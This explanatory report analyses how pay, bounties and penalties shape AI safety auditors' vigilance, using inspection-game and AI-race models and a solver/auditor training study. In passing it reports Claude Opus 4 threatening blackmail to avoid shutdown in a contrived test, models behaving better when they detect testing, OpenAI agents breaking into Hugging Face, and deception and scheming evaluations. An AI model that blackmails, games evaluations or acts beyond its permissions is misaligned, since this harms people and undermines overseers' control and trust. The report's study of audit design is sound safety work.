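# Incentives for vigilant AI auditors: how auditors' pay and penalties affect AI safety

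## What an AI safety audit is, and why its quality is hard to see

An AI safety audit is an outside examination of an AI system, or of the company that built it, to find out whether the system is safe. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more strictly. It uses "frontier" for general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. Its auditors have access to non-public information, and they verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Verifying means confirming a particular claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model, while evaluating means measuring some property of a model or of the organisation that runs it. Most outside assessments don't meet this definition because they rely on public information and public products, and the people who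 do them are often called evaluators. For convenience, this report uses "auditor" for anyone outside the company who tests its systems or checks its claims, and the difference doesn't affect the argument.

An AI safety audit involves four parties. The developer builds the system, knows most about it, and gains by releasing it early. The auditor inspects the system and reports on it. The government can require audits, license auditors or pay them, though in 2026 it mostly leaves the arrangements to the companies. The public, which includes customers, investors, insurers and people who never use the product, lives with the consequences but can't inspect the system itself. Publishing everything would not solve this because, as Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some of the relevant information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training,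 is commercially sensitive. So the auditor inspects the system on the public's behalf, and the public takes the auditor's conclusion largely on trust.

### Who audits frontier AI

The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that promotes AI verification laws (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Several of the best known are nonprofits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures what models can do on their own and reviews developers' risk reports. SecureBio tests what models can do in biology. Transluce studies model behaviour and developers' own tests. Redwood Research works on the risk of humans losing control of AI systems. Apollo Research, a research lab, looks for models that deceive the people in charge of them.

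Commercial firms have begun to join. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will evaluate Anthropic's models. Goodfire, a lab that studies the inner workings of models, will work inside OpenAI. However, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's researchers as the "primary audience" for Goodfire's findings, so Goodfire is closer to a contractor than an auditor. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have also tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding problems that developers then fixed.

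In the autumn of 2026, some of these outside evaluators began working inside AI companies. Six METR employees now have roughly the same hardware, office space and system access at Anthropic as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first "embedded assessors".

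### Procedures, effects and the system itself

These bodies vary a good deal in what they examine. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) follows a UK government review of the field in dividing audits into governance, empirical and technical ones.

A governance audit checks whether a company follows its procedures and principles. Part of Faculty's job is of this kind: in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the company expects embedded evaluators to watch how it operates and verify that it keeps its safety commitments. (The same engagement includes attacking the models to find weaknesses, so real contracts mix the categories.)

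An empirical audit measures how a system already in use affects its users and society. The standard examples, which predate today's frontier models, are audits of racial bias in software that predicts reoffending and of gambling adverts that algorithms showed to children. The closest recent case at a frontier developer affected an outside company rather than users. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit later investigated what the agents had done.

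A technical audit tests the system directly to find out where it can fail. Apollo Research, for example, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, sabotage and "scheming" (covertly pursuing aims the developer did not intend), and published its assessment in July 2026. Such tests vary widely. For the earlier GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of areas including long autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking.

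Only empirical and technical audits can give direct evidence of danger. A governance audit can miss it, because a company may follow every written procedure and still train a dangerous model if the procedures don't cover the right questions. Bova nonetheless found that governance audits were by far the most common kind in the regulations of the time. An empirical audit can happen only once people are exposed to the system, whereas a technical audit can come before release, which is why so much of the hope for AI auditing depends on technical audits.

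However, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative about settings other than the ones tested. Models also increasingly notice when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Mallen still thinks the findings can mean a lot, and cites strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks to pursue a long-term goal. A technical audit therefore provides direct evidence of behaviour only under particular conditions, and its value depends heavily on how well the auditor chose them.

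### Missed faults and false alarms

An auditor can miss a dangerous fault and pass the system, or raise a false alarm by reporting a danger that does not exist.

A well-known experiment shows how hard it can be to tell whether an alarm is false. In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave AI models access to the emails of a fictional user who was having an affair and planned to shut them down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* recounts that the researchers set out to produce blackmail and tried repeatedly to get it, and that when a model found a more innocent way to object, they rewrote the scenario to block it. That summer AISI criticised many tests of this type for relying on anecdote, lacking control conditions and inviting exaggerated readings. Researchers who run them answer that they want to learn what a model is capable of in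 the worst circumstances. Both sides have a point, because the result is sound evidence that the model can resort to blackmail but poor evidence that it would do so in an ordinary office. Presenting it as evidence of ordinary behaviour would be a false alarm.

The two errors are also discovered in different ways. A false alarm delays a company's product and embarrasses the company, which has money, lawyers and full access to the facts, so it will probably contest the finding. Nobody at the company has a comparable reason to contest a clean report. A missed fault can stay hidden until it does damage, and even afterwards if nobody traces the damage back to it.

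In Bova's model, auditors can miss faults but never accuse a safe company. Each auditor has a detection rate, the chance that it finds unsafe behaviour when there is any. A high-quality auditor has paid for the staff and tools needed to find faults, and its detection rate is 0.6 in the paper's main examples. A low-quality auditor has not, and its detection rate is 0.

### What a clean report leaves open

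Suppose 100 AI systems are audited and ten have a dangerous fault. A high-quality auditor with a detection rate of 0.6 finds six faults and issues 94 clean reports, four of them wrong. A low-quality auditor finds nothing and issues 100 clean reports, ten of them wrong.

A reader who sees a single clean report without knowing which auditor wrote it learns almost nothing about the auditor. If each auditor has audited all 100 systems, 100 of the 194 clean reports come from the low-quality auditor. The chance that this report is one of them is therefore about 52%, compared with 50% before the reader saw the result. The reader learns only a little more about the system, whose chance of having a dangerous fault falls from 10% to about 7%.

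A long record, such as six catches in 100 audits, would be a sign of an auditor's competence, but frontier developers release far fewer than 100 systems a year. A worse problem is that developers who know a high-quality auditor is coming may fix their faults beforehand, leaving nothing to catch.

| Situation | Faulty systems among 100 | Faults found | Clean reports | Faulty systems passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
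| High-quality auditor, developers take no notice | 10 | 6 | 94 | 4 |
| Low-quality auditor | 10 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| High-quality auditor, developers fix faults beforehand | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

An auditor good enough to deter every fault has the same public record as one who never looks for faults, because neither reports any. Anyone who judges auditors by the faults they find will rate the two the same.

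Outsiders can learn something about an audit's quality from how much time and access the auditors had. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release, but that it received four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated as significantly worse than that of human researchers. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an outside researcher complained that none of OpenAI's embedded assessors can read the company's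 internal messages.

Each of these facts became public because somebody chose to disclose it or went looking for it. They also describe what went into an audit, not how well it was done, and a team can waste its time whether it has four days or 20. Readers usually can't repeat the work either. When METR reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, it noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the company's case relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR tries to mark which of its own conclusions draw on such evidence, which is good practice, but readers still have to trust METR.

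A developer can judge an auditor's quality better than the government can, because it hosts the auditors, sees which files they ask for and hears their questions. Bova models this imbalance by assuming that companies observe an auditor's quality before deciding how safely to behave, while the government, which pays the auditors, cannot tell the good ones from the bad.

### Why a flat fee buys the cheaper audit

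A more thorough audit costs more because the auditor spends time checking what it would otherwise accept from the company. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance, and at each higher level the auditor checks more for itself. The first level matches the best current practice and relies relatively heavily on what the company chooses to provide. At the second, the auditor sees more non-public information and depends less on the company's claims. At the fourth, the auditor can rule out material deception by the company, which nobody yet knows how to do.

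An audit also takes people who are hard to find, because someone who can tell whether a frontier model is hiding its abilities could probably get a job building one. Anthropic and Accenture already expect to invest at least $1 billion each over five years in the capacity to do embedded evaluation.

A superficial audit avoids most of this expense and may satisfy the same requirement. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who wrote two of the state's bills on AI auditors, worries about companies testing their models as a performance for the public, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only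 because the law demands one.

If the government pays every auditor the same flat fee, auditors still earn more by not investing in quality. In Bova's model, before any government payment, a low-quality auditor breaks even and a high-quality auditor loses 1, in the model's own units. With a government fee of 1.2 for each company audited, the low-quality auditor earns 1.2 and the high-quality auditor earns 0.2. With a fee of 10, they earn 10 and 9. The difference stays at 1 whatever the fee, because the government does not know which auditors are high-quality and so cannot pay them more.

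A flat fee does turn the high-quality auditor's loss into a profit, so an auditor who wants to be thorough can afford to be. This matters for a nonprofit whose staff joined to find dangerous faults, since a plain grant may pay for the people and computers it lacks. The auditors in the model care only about profit, so the argument against flat fees applies most strongly to a market open to anyone, where some entrants will be in it for the money. An industry that needs many more auditors quickly will probably have that kind of market.

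### Payoffs, equilibrium and the last move

The rest of this report uses a few terms from game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. For the auditors above, it is their profit. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium need not be good for any of the players.

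When players move in turn and can see the earlier moves, one can often find the equilibrium by starting with the last move and reasoning backwards. Here the auditor moves first, deciding whether to invest in quality. The developer sees that decision and then either develops its system safely or cuts corners. In the case considered here, the developer does better by being safe if the auditor is high-quality and by cutting corners if it is low-quality. The auditor can foresee this response. With the flat fee of 1.2, it earns 0.2 if it is high-quality and the developer behaves safely, and 1.2 if it is low-quality and the developer cuts corners. It therefore chooses low quality and the developer cuts corners, and neither can do better by changing its choice alone. The public bears the risk of this outcome but has no move in the game.

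To get a different result, the government has to tie the auditor's pay to something it can observe. It can count the faults an auditor reports, and after an accident or a second inspection it can sometimes discover a fault the auditor failed to report. It could therefore pay for each fault reported, or pay every auditor and take the money back from those found to have missed something. Which rewards make an auditor search carefully, and does a more careful search change what developers do?

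## Why auditors look less when few companies cheat

In the flat-fee example, the developer could see how good its auditor was before deciding how safely to behave, but developers often can't. A developer makes many of its safety decisions months before the auditor arrives, and it may not know which models or records the auditor will examine closely. The standard model for such cases is the inspection game, in which one player decides whether to break a rule, another decides whether to check, and neither sees the other's choice first. Game theorists first applied it to arms control in the 1960s, as Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir recount in *Inspection games* (2002), and later to accounting, insurance and environmental monitoring.

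### How often companies cheat and auditors inspect

Suppose a company gains 2 by cheating (cutting corners on safety) and pays a penalty of 10 if an auditor catches it. The auditor can inspect the company properly at a cost of 1, or approve it without a proper inspection at no cost. The auditor earns a bounty of 5 for each company it catches. Let the detection rate, p_h, again be 0.6. If a company cheats and is properly inspected, its expected payoff is 2 − 0.6 × 10 = −4, and the auditor's is 0.6 × 5 − 1 = 2.

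| | Auditor inspects | Auditor does not inspect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company cheats | company −4, auditor 2 | company 2, auditor 0 |
| Company is safe | company 0, auditor −1 | company 0, auditor 0 |

None of these four outcomes is an equilibrium. If every company cheats, every auditor wants to inspect, and if every auditor inspects, every company prefers to be safe. Once every company is safe, inspecting costs each auditor 1 and catches nobody, so the auditors stop and the companies start cheating again. The only equilibrium is a mixture, where some companies cheat and some auditors inspect.

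To find the mixture, start with the auditor. If a share x of companies cheat, an inspection earns 5 with probability 0.6x and always costs 1, so on average it is worth 3x − 1. All auditors inspect when this is above zero and none do when it is below, so the mixture can last only where it is exactly zero:

share of companies cheating = cost of inspecting ÷ (p_h × bounty) = 1 ÷ (0.6 × 5) = 1/3

The company's side works the same way. If auditors inspect a share y of companies, cheating brings in 2 and costs 0.6 × 10 × y in expected penalties. The two balance when:

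share of companies inspected = gain from cheating ÷ (p_h × penalty) = 2 ÷ (0.6 × 10) = 1/3

Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) derive the same formulas in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, but they assume that an inspection never misses a violation, whereas the version in *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) allows for misses.

Auditors look less when few companies cheat because, by the first formula, the average inspection costs more than it earns once the share of cheats drops below a third. Human attention also lapses when faults are rare, but these auditors respond only to money. A flat fee appears in neither formula because an auditor receives it whether or not it inspects.

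The formulas hold only if the bounty and penalty are large enough. If the bounty is below about 1.67, auditors would lose money by inspecting even if every company cheated, so none would inspect. If the penalty is below about 3.33, companies would profit from cheating even if auditors inspected all of them.

### What a heavier penalty does

If the government doubles the penalty to 20, the share of companies inspected falls from a third to a sixth, but the share that cheat stays at a third.

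Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, proved this result for speeding drivers and traffic police. When the fine goes up, drivers slow down at first. The police then have less reason to patrol, so they patrol less, and speeding returns to its old level. Tsebelis was objecting to the argument, made by economists since Gary Becker in the 1960s, that a heavier penalty means less crime. He said they were treating the chance of meeting a police officer like the chance of rain, which doesn't depend on what anybody does. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls Tsebelis's result the "strategic incentive effect", meaning that each player's incentives change only the other player's behaviour.

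Tsebelis also applied the argument to regulated industries, and to rewards as well as punishments. Suppose someone gives AI companies free safety tools, which lowers the gain from cheating from 2 to 1. In this game, auditors then inspect half as often, and just as many companies cheat as before.

Penalties remain useful. In the example, every company cheats when the penalty is 3, but only a third do when it is 10. Above the threshold, a heavier penalty still saves money on inspections, and Tsebelis notes that the head of an organisation might want one for that reason.

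Tsebelis offered little evidence from real crime. He relied mainly on a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter. That finding is consistent with either no effect or one that was hard to measure. His critics challenged the model instead. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), Bianco argued that the players should meet repeatedly rather than once, which is closer to how METR or Apollo Research deals with a frontier developer. But repetition does not always stop the players from choosing at random. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) proves that both sides still do so in a version that goes back to the game theorist Melvin Dresher, where an inspector has to spread a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods. Tsebelis later reported in *Penalty and Crime* (1993) that his penalty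 result held in two richer models, but acknowledged that other models contradict it.

One of the contradictions comes from Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations, in which players meet in pairs and sometimes copy a more successful player. With an unlimited number of players, cheating and inspecting rise and fall in cycles that never settle. With a limited number, chance eventually ends the cycle, and everyone on one side behaves the same way. Cheating is then likely to die out if penalties are either high or only slightly larger than the gain from cheating, while intermediate penalties work worst. But when inspectors are extremely rare compared with the people they inspect, the size of the penalty again makes no difference.

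Frontier AI has few developers and few auditors, so results for small numbers of players are relevant. However, the players in these simulations can only copy one another, so cheating can never return once it has died out, whereas a real company can think of cheating by itself. It seems safer to conclude that heavier penalties may work better than Tsebelis thought, but that nobody should rely on them without also changing auditors' incentives.

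### What a bigger bounty does

Doubling the bounty to 10 halves the share of companies that cheat, from a third to a sixth, and leaves the share inspected unchanged. Tsebelis concluded more generally that reducing violations requires changing the monitor's payoffs. In this game, cheating also falls when inspections become cheaper, for example through better access to a company's records. A higher detection rate lowers both the share of companies that cheat and the share inspected.

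| Out of 300 companies | Inspected | Cheat | Cheat and are caught | Cheat and get away with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 100 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Penalty doubled to 20 | 50 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Bounty doubled to 10 | 100 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Detection rate raised to 0.8 | 75 | 75 | 15 | 60 |

Doubling the penalty and doubling the bounty both cut the number of catches from 20 to 10, so a government that counted only catches could not tell the two policies apart. But doubling the penalty leaves more than twice as many companies cheating undetected as doubling the bounty does. Doubling the bounty also doesn't increase the total the government pays in bounties, because 20 bounties of 5 and 10 bounties of 10 both come to 100.

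However, no bounty can eliminate cheating. Auditors who depend on bounties for their income have no reason to look if no company cheats, and even a bounty of 50 would leave one company in 30 cheating.

Paying enforcers this way is much older than game theory. *The Private Enforcement of Law* (Landes and Posner, 1974) describes how English authorities for centuries paid bounties for catching and convicting offenders, and how the Crown shared fines with whoever had enforced the law. England gradually abandoned the system in the nineteenth century. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, the economists Becker and Stigler (1974) wanted to bring much of it back. They worried mainly about bribery, because an official on a fixed salary may take money to ignore an offense, whereas one who keeps the whole fine has little reason to settle for less. Under their proposal, an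 enforcer who lost a case would pay the defendant's legal costs. They also considered punishing weak enforcement and discussed bonds that a dishonest enforcer would forfeit, but *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime, Measurement, and Justice* (Adamson and Rentschler, 2021) quotes them as preferring to reward success.

Landes and Posner found that when enforcers keep the fines, a higher fine raises the chance of catching an offender. In the inspection game, a higher fine lowers that chance, even if the auditor keeps it. The results differ because in Landes and Posner's model, enforcers put effort into each offence, and a larger fine justifies more effort, while in the inspection game the auditor must also pay to examine companies that turn out to be safe. AI audits look more like the inspection game, because a dangerous fault in a model usually isn't obvious until someone examines it.

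Landes and Posner were nevertheless sceptical of the proposal. A government may set a very high fine so that it can deter people while catching few of them, but private enforcers will respond to the high fine by spending more on catching people, which can lead to more enforcement than the offences justify.

Bounties have a worse problem if the auditor can accuse a safe company, a possibility that both Bova's model and the worked example leave out. Adamson and Rentschler modelled a police officer who earns a bonus for each solved case, risks a reprimand for each false conviction, and divides a fixed budget between patrolling and investigating. As the incentives got stronger, crime first fell and then rose, while the share of cases solved went up. An officer with too little to fear from a false conviction investigates less carefully, which makes thieves less likely to be punished and innocent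 people more likely. An AI auditor that earned money for every alarm might report contrived blackmail results like the one AISI criticised, unless someone checked its reports.

The number of auditors also matters. A single enforcer who is paid for each detection may hold back, because strong deterrence would cut its income. The economics paper *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* builds on earlier models of such an enforcer and supports this argument. One small auditor among many has no such reason to hold back, since its own work hardly changes how many companies cheat. But AI auditing is a small field, so the larger auditors might well notice that deterrence reduces their income.

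### Training one AI model to audit another

At Princeton, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, applied the same reasoning to AI training. One language model, the solver, answers questions, and another, the auditor, decides whether to challenge the answers. Ordinary training can reward the solver for a plausible guess even when it is wrong, so guessing plays the part of cheating. Their equilibrium has the same structure as the inspection game's:

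share of good answers = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) ÷ (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

share of answers audited = gain from a bad answer ÷ (solver's reward after a good verdict − its reward after a bad one)

With a reward of 5, an audit cost of 1 and no penalty for false alarms, four answers in five are good. This matches the earlier formula for an auditor who never misses. If the auditor faces a penalty of 1 for a false alarm, only two answers in three are good, because auditing is less attractive. A heavier punishment for the solver again reduces auditing but does not change the share of good answers.

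Agarwal and colleagues at Princeton showed that the models would not reliably move towards this equilibrium, and did not want them to settle there. They preferred a solver that answers well and an auditor that seldom needs to step in. Fixed rewards can't sustain that outcome, because the solver would start guessing once the auditor checked less. But models change only a little with each training step, so the researchers tried to keep them near this outcome by adjusting the rewards during training.

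They tested this on programming problems with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor read the program and either let it pass or wrote one test meant to expose a bug. Separate, trusted tests established whether the program worked. After each of 80 rounds, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards for the next round, favouring those that had recently given good results on problems kept out of training. The scoring of those results gave the most credit for correct programs, some for bugs the auditor caught and a little for declining to answer, and it heavily penalised missed bugs.

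Agarwal and colleagues compared the adjustable rewards with three main alternatives. In one, both models trained on a fixed right-or-wrong reward. In another, they trained on a more detailed set of fixed rewards. In the third, the solver trained alone for the same total number of steps. Every wrong program the solver submitted counted as a hallucination. On separate test problems, the adjustable rewards cut the hallucination rate from 62% to 29%, while the alternatives all ended at about 60% or above. The reported 52% reduction is relative to the best of the three. On LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems, the rate was 57% with the adjustable rewards and 84% with the fixed right-or-wrong reward, a reduction of 32%.

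Part of the improvement came from declining to answer. On LiveCodeBench, the solver with adjustable rewards declined much more often and solved fewer problems overall than the one with the fixed right-or-wrong reward. It also scored lower than the untrained model on the group's own measure of overall value. When it did answer, it was right more often than any of the others. Each method had only one training run, so it is unclear how much luck contributed.

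The study supports a modest claim about audit firms, that a fixed pay scheme that looks reasonable can work badly when pay changes the behaviour of both sides. The main comparisons don't test Tsebelis's penalty result, which would require raising only the solver's punishment and seeing whether auditing fell. The controller also had information that no government has, because trusted tests revealed which bugs the auditor had missed. It could then change everyone's rewards before the next round. The models also have no clients to keep or reputation to lose, and they can't take bribes.

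### When companies see the auditor's effort first

Bounties can backfire if the auditor commits to a level of effort that companies see before deciding whether to cheat. Avenhaus and colleagues call this "leadership" by the inspector. In the worked example, an auditor that commits to inspecting slightly more than a third of companies deters all of them, and loses about 0.33 per company because it never catches anyone. If it commits to slightly less than a third, every company cheats and the auditor earns about 0.67 per company, so an auditor interested only in bounties will choose the lower rate.

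An auditor that is bothered by cheating might deter it when the bounty for catching cheaters is small but allow it when the bounty is large. Suppose each company that cheats bothers the auditor as much as losing 2 would. With a bounty of 5, the auditor prefers to deter every company, but if the bounty rises to 12, the income from catching cheaters outweighs its discomfort and it lets them all cheat. Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, found a similar reversal, in which stronger incentives to enforce the law lead to more violations when the inspector moves first.

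Tsebelis had claimed that his equilibrium also holds when one player moves first, because police who inspected more than they needed to would cut back as soon as people obeyed the law. That is true of police who can change their minds, but Andreozzi's inspector can't. AI auditors are probably somewhere in between. A developer can see that six METR employees have moved into its offices, and METR can't easily withdraw them the next morning, but the developer may not know which files they will read closely. Bova's model mainly covers the visible part, the auditor's investment in quality.

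## How an auditor changes a race between AI companies

In the inspection game, a company's gain from cheating doesn't depend on what other companies do. But a frontier developer that cuts corners mainly gains time, and the value of that time depends on its rivals. Bova therefore places the auditors in a race between AI companies. He takes the race from *To regulate or not*, in which Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) studied when competition leads companies to neglect safety and when regulation would help.

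### The race without an auditor

Two companies compete to build a powerful AI system. A safe company needs W rounds of development to finish. An unsafe company skips the safety work and moves s times as fast, so it needs only W/s rounds. The first to finish wins a prize B, and companies that finish together share it. An unsafe company also faces a probability p_r of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

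Both companies sell products during the race, and the faster one gets more of the market. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study in which language models play the same race, gives typical earnings per round for s = 1.5. Two safe companies earn 1 each, and two unsafe companies earn 2 each. When a safe company meets an unsafe one, the safe company earns 0.6 and the unsafe one 2.4. An unsafe company therefore earns more in every round, whatever its rival does, even before counting the prize or any disaster. These earnings hardly matter in the cases Bova considers, where the prize is worth 100 per round, so the calculations below leave them out.

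Payoffs are averaged per round because an unsafe company finishes sooner. A safe winner collects the prize B over W rounds, so it earns B/W per round. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) explains that an unsafe winner collects the same prize in W/s rounds, so it earns sB/W per round. The model therefore treats getting the technology earlier as a benefit in itself.

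Bova's running example has a speed advantage of 1.5, a disaster risk of 0.6 and B/W = 100. If both companies are safe, each wins half the time and earns 50 on average. An unsafe company always beats a safe one, which gets nothing. The win is worth 150 per round, but the unsafe company avoids disaster only 40% of the time, so its expected payoff is 60. If both companies are unsafe, each has an expected payoff of 30.

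Both companies would be better off if neither cut corners, but each does better by cutting corners whatever the other does. If its rival is safe, a company gets 60 by cutting corners instead of 50, and if its rival cuts corners, it gets 30 instead of nothing. A 60% chance of losing everything does not deter them, because a safe company with an unsafe rival loses anyway.

### When competition selects safety

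Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 companies that race in pairs, without assuming that the companies work all this out. From time to time a company compares its earnings with another's, and the more the other earns, the more likely the company is to copy its strategy. Very occasionally a company tries a strategy at random. Competition "selects" safety if one safe company is more likely to convert an unsafe population than one unsafe company is to convert a safe one.

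In a large population, this comes down to asking which strategy earns more against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. In the example, safety scores 50 + 0 = 50 and cutting corners scores 60 + 30 = 90, so competition selects unsafe development. More generally, the answer depends on (1 − p_r)s, which is an unsafe company's speed multiplied by its chance of avoiding disaster:

competition selects safety when (1 − p_r)s is below 1/3

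companies as a group do better by being safe when (1 − p_r)s is below 1

The dilemma zone lies between the two, where the disaster risk is above 1 − 1/s but below 1 − 1/(3s). For s = 1.5 it runs from 0.33 to 0.78, which includes Bova's example of 0.6. Above 0.78, the danger is great enough that companies choose safety without regulation. Below 0.33, the companies gain collectively from taking the risk, because the prize arrives sooner and disasters are rare enough. A larger speed advantage moves the zone up and makes it narrower. If skipping safety work made a company four times as fast, the zone would run from 0.75 to 0.92.

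Bova describes the lower boundary as the point where society prefers safety, but the model adds up only the companies' payoffs to determine what society prefers. Counting harm to anyone else would move that boundary down.

The upper boundary depends on the questionable assumption that a safe company gets no prize even when its unsafe rival's project ends in disaster. If the surviving company took the prize instead, and disasters struck unsafe companies independently, safety would score 110 in the example, only slightly more than the 108 for cutting corners.

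Adding companies makes the dilemma worse. With five companies and s = 1.5, Han and colleagues put the upper boundary at 0.94, while the lower one stays at 0.33. A larger group is more likely to contain an unsafe company, and a single unsafe company is enough to beat all the safe ones.

Han and colleagues tested whether companies could deter each other from unsafe development by retaliating. They added a company that starts out safe and then copies whatever its rival did in the previous round. This did not change the boundaries, because by the time the company reacts, its rival is already ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) allows more room for restraint, since its two firms can change speed at any time and a disaster ends the profits of both. Even so, racing by both firms remains an equilibrium when safety research advances almost as fast as the maximum speed of AI development.

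If the prize is so distant that product sales are worth far more per round than the prize, companies tend to choose safety on their own, and may even be more cautious than their joint interests require. Bova's examples assume a short race for a large prize, which seems more relevant to companies that expect a breakthrough soon.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence on how real people behave in the race. Its players faced maximum disaster risks of 10%, 60% or 90%. They made fewer unsafe choices at the highest risk, as the model predicts, but falling behind led them to make more. A model in which each company is always safe or always unsafe can't represent that second effect, so a frontier developer that has just lost its lead may be harder to deter than calculated.

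### What the auditor changes

The original race already included a simple form of detection. In each round, the public had some chance of discovering an unsafe company's behaviour and would then stop using its product for that round. In a short race, neither this loss of sales nor a longer one moved either boundary, because the company could still win the prize. A penalty can deter companies in such a race only if it affects who wins.

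*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which safe companies can slow down unsafe rivals, for example by reporting them or refusing to share knowledge, but also slow themselves down by doing so. When the punishment was severe enough to stop both companies, competition selected safety throughout the dilemma zone, but a race between a punisher and an unsafe company never finished. An auditor has the advantage of being able to slow one company without slowing the other.

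In Bova's version, a high-quality auditor catches an unsafe company with probability p_h. The company must then continue at φ times a safe company's speed. If φ = 0.5, it moves at half the speed of a safe company and a third of its own former speed. Each company's chance of winning is proportional to its speed, so the caught company's chance against a safe one is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1), or one in three.

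The table gives the four payoffs, first as fractions of B/W and then for the example, with p_h = 0.6 and φ = 0.5. They are calculated from a corrected version of Bova's payoffs, explained below.

| Company | Rival | Payoff as a fraction of B/W | No auditor | High-quality auditor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | Safe | 1/2 | 50 | 50 |
| Safe | Unsafe | p_h ÷ (1 + φ) | 0 | 40 |
| Unsafe | Safe | (1 − p_h)(1 − p_r)s + p_h φ ÷ (1 + φ) | 60 | 44 |
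| Unsafe | Unsafe | (1 − p_h²)(1 − p_r)s ÷ 2 | 30 | 19.2 |

Two safe companies earn what they did before, since the auditor has nothing to find.

Without an auditor, a safe company with an unsafe rival gets nothing. An auditor catches the rival 60% of the time, and the safe company wins two-thirds of those races, which gives it a payoff of 40.

The unsafe company in that race escapes detection 40% of the time and then expects 60, as before. The other 60% of the time, it is caught and has a one in three chance of a prize worth 100 per round. Its expected payoff is therefore 24 + 20 = 44. The 20 is not reduced for disaster risk, because the model assumes that a company under the auditor's restrictions is no longer dangerous.

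If both companies are unsafe and the auditor catches only one, the other wins easily. If the auditor catches both, neither earns anything. Bova assumes this second result, in effect setting φ = 0, to keep the formulas simple.

With this auditor, safety is the better choice against either kind of rival. Against a safe rival, a company gets 50 by being safe and 44 by being unsafe, and against an unsafe rival it gets 40 and 19.2. Much of the change comes from the safe company's payoff against an unsafe rival, which rises by 40. An unsafe company's payoff falls by 16 against a safe rival and by about 11 against an unsafe one. In this race, the auditor therefore gives a company that wants to be safe some assurance that it won't automatically lose, as well as threatening companies that cut corners.

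### Corrections to the published formulas

Both the preprint and the journal version of Bova's paper leave the factor s out of one payoff, the one to an unsafe company that escapes detection while racing a safe one. This is almost certainly a misprint. Han and colleagues include s in both the original race model and their 2020 paper on incentives, and without it the payoffs don't produce the upper boundary that Bova quotes for the dilemma zone.

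The text also reverses two inequalities. It uses p for the chance of avoiding disaster, and states that competition selects safety when p is greater than 1/(3s) and that society prefers safety when p is greater than 1/s. Both should read "less than", as the original race confirms. As written, they imply that companies become more careful as their shortcuts become less dangerous.

The text also contains a smaller error. It gives the chance that a slowed company overtakes a safe one as φ/(φ + s), but the safe company moves at speed 1, so the φ/(φ + 1) in the payoff table is right.

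### How much detection is enough

With the corrected payoffs, and a prize large enough to ignore everything else, competition selects safety when:

(1 − p_r)s is below [1 + 2p_h(1 − φ) ÷ (1 + φ)] ÷ [(1 − p_h)(3 + p_h)]

With no auditor, p_h is 0 and the right-hand side is 1/3, as before. With p_h = 0.6 and φ = 0.5, it rises to about 0.97, close to the value of 1 at which the companies as a group start to prefer safety. For s = 1.5, the dilemma zone shrinks from 0.33–0.78 to 0.33–0.35.

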